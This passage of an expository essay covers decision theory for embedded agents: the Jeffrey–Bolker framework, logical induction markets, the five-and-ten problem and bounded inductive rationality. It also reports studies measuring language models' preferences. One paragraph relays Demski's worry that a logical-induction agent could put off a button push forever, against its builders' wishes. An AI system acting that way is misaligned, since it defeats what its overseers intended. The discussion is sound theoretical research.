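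One reader of Herrmann and colleagues' post replied that Savage's framework can be rich if one interprets its terms broadly. On this reading, an action is anything the agent ranks, and a state is anything that determines the consequence when combined with the action. The mathematics allows a state to include the agent. This is correct, but it makes the other problem worse, because if "I take the bus" is part of a state, the agent has to specify what walking would lead to in a state in which it takes the bus.

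In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I take the bus" is a proposition like any other, and the agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", so it never has to imagine rain causing a war. Jeffrey thought this was the main advantage of his theory. Mongin and Baccelli object that merging acts, states and consequences blurs the concepts without explaining how they are related. Nothing in P or U distinguishes "I take the bus", which the agent can bring about, from "it rains", which it can't. One has to add that information, along with an evidential or causal decision rule. Broome suggests reading the framework as a theory of how good things are and leaving the question of what to do to another theory.

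The theory's austerity also has a drawback. Because averaging rules out propositions with probability zero, an agent certain that it will take the $10 assigns no desirability to taking the $5. It avoids dividing by zero only by not evaluating that option. Herrmann and colleagues accept this, and think that much counterfactual talk is about the future. Someone who enters the empty one of two rooms and says "I should have entered the other" may be learning which room to enter next time. This account works when similar choices recur, and they admit that it does not cover every use of counterfactuals. Mongin and Baccelli call the ban on zero probabilities "unpalatable", since such events matter in game theory and when one agent makes a series of decisions.

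### A button that may never be pushed

Demski also objects to the requirement that utility be computable. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. A string of digits can represent a history of the world, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program can calculate the utility by searching for the 1, but on the history 000000… it searches forever, because no finite number of zeros shows that the 1 will never come. This preference is therefore not a computable function of worlds. The example is a version of the procrastination paradox, in which putting off the push for one more day always seems harmless.

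In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent only needs a probability that it will push the button at some point. Suppose the probability of never pushing is 1/2, and the probability that the first push comes on day t is 1/2^(t+1), which is 1/4 for day 1 and 1/8 for day 2. After n days without a push, the remaining push days have a total prior probability of 1/2^(n+1), and never pushing has a prior probability of 1/2, so the conditional probability of an eventual push is 1/(2^n + 1).

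| Days without a push | Probability of an eventual push | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

Each update is simple arithmetic, although the utility function on complete histories is uncomputable. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so this agent pushes it immediately.

Kosoy replies that the example works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that a series of coin flips selects a random computer program at the beginning of time, and that the button goes down on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. Simulating any number of days is easy, but the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which is uncomputable. The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. Defining utility on propositions therefore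 makes the calculation possible for some beliefs but not for others. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities.

Kosoy also thinks the framework is neither sufficient nor necessary for handling ontological crises. It allows "my friends are well" to keep its desirability when the agent's theory of physics changes, but a full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary expectations with ones suited to an agent that cannot settle on a single probability distribution. Kosoy acknowledges caveats, chiefly a "monotonicity principle" that restricts what the agent can want.

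Demski later conceded that the essay had set up a "false dichotomy for illustration", since one can reject complete worlds and computable utilities separately. Kosoy's objection about sufficiency stands. Bolker's axioms constrain an agent's preferences at one time but do not determine how it should extend them to newly acquired concepts. Demski's preferred position rests more on logical induction than on Bolker's axioms.

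### Different beliefs, same preferences

In Savage's theory, preferences determine the agent's probabilities exactly. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework they usually don't. Set the desirability of a certain truth, such as "it rains or it doesn't", at 0. Mongin and Baccelli give the rule for changing P and U without changing the ranking of any propositions:

P′(X) = P(X)[cU(X) + 1] and U′(X) = aU(X) / [cU(X) + 1].

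Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps cU(X) + 1 positive for every X. The ranking stays the same because U′ rises whenever U rises. With a = 1 and c = 1/2, a simple case looks like this:

| | Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Desirability of rain | Desirability of no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second agent | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | −2 |

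Both agents prefer rain to a tautology and a tautology to no rain. The second agent thinks rain is more likely, but cares less about getting it and more about missing it. This example only illustrates the rule, since with so few propositions many other numbers would give the same ranking. By Bolker's theorem, only the changes allowed by the rule preserve the ranking in the full infinite algebra.

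Savage infers probabilities from bets, which requires gambles that can attach any prize to any event. Jeffrey's agent does not have to consider such gambles, so its preferences do not fix a unique probability function. One can restore uniqueness by assuming that desirability has no upper or lower limit, or by adding the agent's judgments about which propositions are more probable. Mongin and Baccelli find the first assumption artificial, and the second approach no longer derives beliefs from preferences alone.

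This looseness also affects attempts to recover the older theories. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, adds conditional propositions to Jeffrey's framework and derives the theories of von Neumann and Savage from it under special assumptions. Mongin and Baccelli object that Savage's formula keeps its meaning only if the probabilities are fixed, so Bradley needs one of the extra assumptions. The looseness matters if one hopes to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, but less so if one takes its probabilities as given.

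### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Richness assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that it can usefully do so while it is still deciding. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines their argument from betting. Suppose someone is choosing between walking and taking the bus, and a bookmaker offers them a $90 ticket that pays $100 if they take the bus. They can gain $10 by buying the ticket and taking the bus. Whether they accept depends on how much they mind the bus, and is no evidence of how likely they thought they were to take it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi stresses that his claim is that unconditional probabilities for one's options are of no use in deliberation, not that they lead to contradiction.

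Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects this. He argues that a person who is deliberating is uncertain what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty. He also argues that someone with no probabilities for their own options would lack probabilities for some other propositions too. For example, if Hájek is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could have no probability for "my wife will be worried".

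Liu and Price (2019) think in *Heart of DARCness* that the dispute is partly about words. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now pacing the garden, thinking over new evidence. We can say either that she still holds the old probability or that she is between probabilities. Similar gaps occur whenever updating takes time, so they don't count against Levi's view in particular.

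The Jeffrey–Bolker framework can largely accommodate Levi's view when it ranks acts. The desirability of "I take the bus" depends on how likely various results are if the agent takes the bus, and the probability that it will take the bus cancels out. But the agent needs that probability to evaluate "I take the bus or I walk", and Bolker's theorem covers every proposition in the algebra. If a deliberating agent really can't assign that probability, the theorem does not apply to it. This problem mostly doesn't affect the button example, because defenders of Levi's thesis allow an agent to predict what it will do on other days.

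### Measured preferences of language models

When researchers fit utility functions to language models' choices, the options being ranked resemble Jeffrey's propositions more than complete worlds. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They fitted each outcome with a utility that varies randomly around an average, so that occasional inconsistent answers count as noise. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the values of particular candidates winning, weighted by their probabilities, as the desirability formula requires.

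Later work has replicated the rankings but found little evidence that models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

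The numbers also depend on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The order of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In Jeffrey's theory, this may reflect a change in beliefs rather than values, because the desirability of a short description depends on what else the model takes to be true. Rankings of propositions alone could not show which had changed, because they do not uniquely determine the probabilities.

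A change in background beliefs is a less natural explanation for the results that Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar report in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They wrote seven versions of each outcome, each with more of whatever made it attractive, and compared every version with the same fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose the outcome at least as often at every step. GPT-5.4 did so in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions. The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such inconsistency. It reports cycles that no single ranking can explain, and finds that a mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking does. Such a model would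 have several desirability functions, and a different one could govern its choice from one question to the next.

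## Logical induction: beliefs without logical omniscience

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework lets an agent assign probabilities to its own acts, but these are still ordinary probabilities, so the agent must know every logical consequence of what it believes. Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI published in 2016, drops this requirement and describes how a computable reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet worked out.

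### Why probability theory requires omniscience

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. Someone may know the program but not its input, perhaps because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. In that case, observation would settle the question. Or they may know everything about the computer but not have had time to work out the answer, perhaps because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and thinking can resolve it.

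Probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about logical facts. If A implies B, the theory requires P(A) ≤ P(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so A implies B, and the agent must be at least as sure of B as it is of A. If B is false, the same argument applies to "not B", so B must have probability 0. In either case, the agent cannot give B the natural probability of 1/10.

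The statistician I. J. Good pointed out the problem in 1950. Savage returned to it in 1967, asking for a theory that accounts for the time and effort thinking takes. In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, under which people must respect an implication only once they have proved it, and called for a correspondingly weaker ban on Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their approach close to Hacking's in spirit, but they object that his standard doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when people need them.

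### Why no program can do it exactly

Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability among the open problems for an agent that has to model its world from inside. No program can assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic while giving 1 to whatever the usual axioms prove and 0 to whatever they refute. If such a program existed, someone could write another program D that looks up the probability assigned to "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if this is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so the axioms can prove what it outputs. If the probability was at least 1/2, D outputs 0 and the probability should have been 0, while if it was below 1/2, D outputs 1 and the probability should have been 1.

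A more modest plan is to start with a naive prior and condition on theorems as they are proved. Suppose the prior treats unrelated sentences as independent tosses of a fair coin, and a proof then shows that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which was one of four equally likely cases, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Each further proof that A implies a new sentence halves the odds of A again, and after ten such proofs in a row the probability is below 1/1000. Each proof that "not A" implies a new sentence doubles the odds. Both A and "not A" have infinitely many consequences, so if the axioms neither prove nor disprove A, the agent's belief in A can swing back and forth forever, depending only on the order in which the theorems are proved.

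### A market in sentences

Logical induction requires that nobody can make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistakes, but it doesn't require exact consistency on any given day. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ, and this price is its probability for φ. It must buy or sell any number of shares at these prices. A separate "deductive process", such as a program that searches for proofs, adds proved sentences to a list, Dₙ.

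A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, stating how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at that day's prices. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot abruptly switch it from buying to selling.

Most sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false to all sentences that agrees with Dₙ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

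Suppose, for example, that the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in Dₙ, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even though neither sentence is ever proved. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

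The criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books in two ways. It applies only to bookmakers whose strategies an efficient program can carry out, and it allows the reasoner to lose a finite amount while learning.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists all efficient traders one after another, and on day n considers the first n of them.
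2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales down or stops its trades so that it can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. It adds up the orders of all these copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The result is one large trader that exploits the market if any efficient trader does.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's order for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

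The total gain over all days is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. The large trader therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The prices in step 4 depend on the large trader's order, which itself depends on the prices, but a solution exists because the order varies continuously with the prices. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, lowers it by the number it wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by brute force.

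Using traders also relaxes the realizability assumption. A Bayesian hypothesis has to predict the agent's observations, but a trader may only correct the prices of φ and "not φ" when they don't add up to $1, which it can do without representing what φ means. The reasoner's beliefs combine many such corrections, and no single trader has to contain a model of the world.

### A trader in digits of π

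Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at position f(n) is a 7", where f grows so fast that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Assume that sevens make up a tenth of these digits, and that no rule available to an efficient trader, even a rule that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion of sevens.

Suppose the price of φₙ is 8 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can start buying when the price drops below 9 cents, and buy as much as its limit allows at 8 cents or below. The limit is one unsettled share in total, so the trader waits for earlier digits to be calculated before buying more. Without the limit, it might hold thousands of unsettled shares that are all worthless in some plausible world, and its possible losses would be unbounded.

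In the long run, a tenth of its shares pay $1. A thousand shares bought at 8 cents cost $80 and pay about $100. These gains would continue forever, so the trader would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the price of φₙ on day n can therefore be 8 cents or less only finitely often. The same argument works for 9.9 cents or any other price below 10, and a trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high. So Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1/10. The price of each sentence moves to 0 or 1 once there has been time to calculate the digit.

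### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive their other theorems in much the same way, by describing a trader that would profit if the theorem failed.

The simplest is that prices converge. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must approach a limit. This rules out the naive prior's endless swings. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they form an ordinary probability distribution that assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. This doesn't contradict the argument about program D, because a program can compute each day's prices but not their limits.

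Timely learning is a more useful result than correct limits, which one could easily get by giving every sentence probability 0 until someone proved it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but we can prove this from the axioms only for one input at a time, by running the program. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, however long the proof. By day n, a logical inductor gives the nth such sentence a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof won't arrive for another million years. It also learns to make its probabilities for the three possible outputs add up to about 1, before it knows which is correct.

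Logical inductors are calibrated in a qualified sense. Among the sentences in a suitable sequence that get a probability near 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that each block has one unpredictable digit that decides whether its sentences are all true or all false. A probability of 50% is right for every sentence, but after a large block the proportion of true sentences can be far from half.

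The theorems on self-trust matter most for an embedded agent because it has to reason about its own reasoning. A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence is close to its expectation of its future probability, so it doesn't expect that probability to move in a particular direction. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 95%, its current probability for φ is at least 95%. Sentences about its own prices don't lead to contradiction. The price on day n of the sentence "this sentence's price on day n will be below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents as n grows, and no efficient trader can find a bias in it.

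### What it leaves open

All these guarantees concern the long run. The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day, since one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor. There is also no program that can calculate how long to wait before the price of a provable sentence gets within a given distance of $1, because it could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and that problem is undecidable.

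The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use, and compare it to the uncomputable prediction method behind AIXI. Users cannot direct it at a particular question, so it does not meet Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve nor a usable estimate of the computation a task will take.

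For sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the price settles strictly between 0 and 1, and it need not reflect whether the sentence is true. Suppose a program runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove this. A logical inductor learns not to expect the program to stop within any number of steps it can calculate, but it always assigns some probability to the program stopping eventually.

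### Estimated utility in place of a utility function

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes using such a market for preferences as well as beliefs. Utility becomes a "logically uncertain variable", which has a formula that defines it but may be impossible for the agent to calculate. The agent estimates it from prices instead. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the sentences "utility is above 0", "above 0.25", "above 0.5" and "above 0.75" cost 100, 80, 50 and 10 cents. The average price is 60 cents, which gives a rough estimate of 0.6, and smaller steps between the thresholds give a better one. The agent can revise its estimates however it likes, as long as they are not too easy to exploit.

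Logical induction replaces Bolker's axioms with a standard that a computable agent can meet, but it also brings the problem of undecidable sentences. In the button example, the agent pushes immediately because waiting has no benefit. Demski admits that if waiting did have a benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off the push forever. Suppose that pushing today is worth 10, pushing on any later day is worth 11, and never pushing is worth −10. Waiting looks better whenever the agent's probability of an eventual push is above 20/21, or about 95%. If that probability stays at 97%, the agent waits every day. No finite number of days without a push can refute "I will push it eventually", so the agent may never lose the bets that express this belief.

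Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem, since people who built such a system might strongly object to what it did. He leaves open what feedback would prevent it. Kosoy argues in a review that the essay has not shown how logical induction would provide a full theory of preferences over propositions.

### Two obstacles to a theory of choice

An agent with good estimates of utility still needs a rule for choosing an action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that the obvious rule, which is to estimate utility conditional on each available action and take the action with the highest estimate, can fail on the five-and-ten problem.

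Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the agent's utility will be close to zero if it takes the $10, and the bet is void if it doesn't. No other trader has enough money to correct the estimate, so the agent takes the $5, the rich trader loses nothing, and the same thing happens the next day. The criterion protects the reasoner only from bets that are eventually settled, and bets on untaken actions are never settled. Sam Eisenstat replied that proofs can repair this particular case, but that it stands for harder cases in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

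Forced exploration also fixes the simple case, but it fails when something predicts the agent. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability the market assigned to it taking the $5. An agent that explores 1% of the time gets about $104 if it normally takes the $5 and about $11 if it normally takes the $10. But the market cannot predict which days the agent will explore. On those days its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so the $10 bill always looks $5 better. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets about $11 instead of $104.

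The second obstacle concerns what an agent should do with information it already has. Suppose the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent receives an extra $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. Before the agent learns the bit, its best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1. If the predictor is accurate, this is worth $57.50 on average, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. Once the agent knows that the bit is 0, however, taking the $5 costs it $5, so it learns always to take the $10. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player who wants to hide a strong hand must sometimes accept a cost when holding a weak one.

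Updateless decision theory handles such cases by choosing the policy that would have looked best before the information arrived. A Bayesian agent can do this by going back to its prior. A logical inductor's early prices are not such a prior, because its later beliefs come from further thinking rather than from conditioning the early ones on evidence. Demski and Garrabrant add that the updateless approach works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but an embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

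### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply the inductive approach directly to choices. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. It picks one, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards for the other options are undefined.

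The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" has to meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It rejects hypotheses only for good reason. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

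Together these conditions remove the spurious belief in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, and the agent always takes the $5 and estimates its reward at 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields the predicted reward, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to 1. To avoid overestimating, it then has to take the $10 in nearly every round. A rich trader can maintain a false conditional belief because nobody tests it, but here the agent must test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than its estimate.

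The conditions also lead to sensible choices about bets on digits of π. Suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount x, which changes from round to round. Bayesian theory only recommends calculating the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, it learns to bet on the digit when x is below 1/2 and to take x when x is above 1/2.

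In another of their examples, a logically omniscient agent has no consistent choice. One option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the sure 1/2, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

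Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computationally bounded agents can satisfy the criterion. If some option guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent learns to get at least that much, so in the long run it avoids Dutch books. It also learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their average payoff. When two such agents play a game, they can converge to any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such pattern, but the agents may converge to a different one.

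The theory is narrower than the one it would replace. It applies to repeated decisions, not to the odds someone should accept on a single conjecture. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give general advice about such odds. Their agent is designed to maximise the reward of the present decision, whatever the effect on later ones. The required tests are acceptable when each can lose at most one round's reward, but not when a single mistake can do permanent damage. The agent learns only from rewards it receives after each choice, so the theory does not cover a preference such as wanting the button to be pushed eventually.
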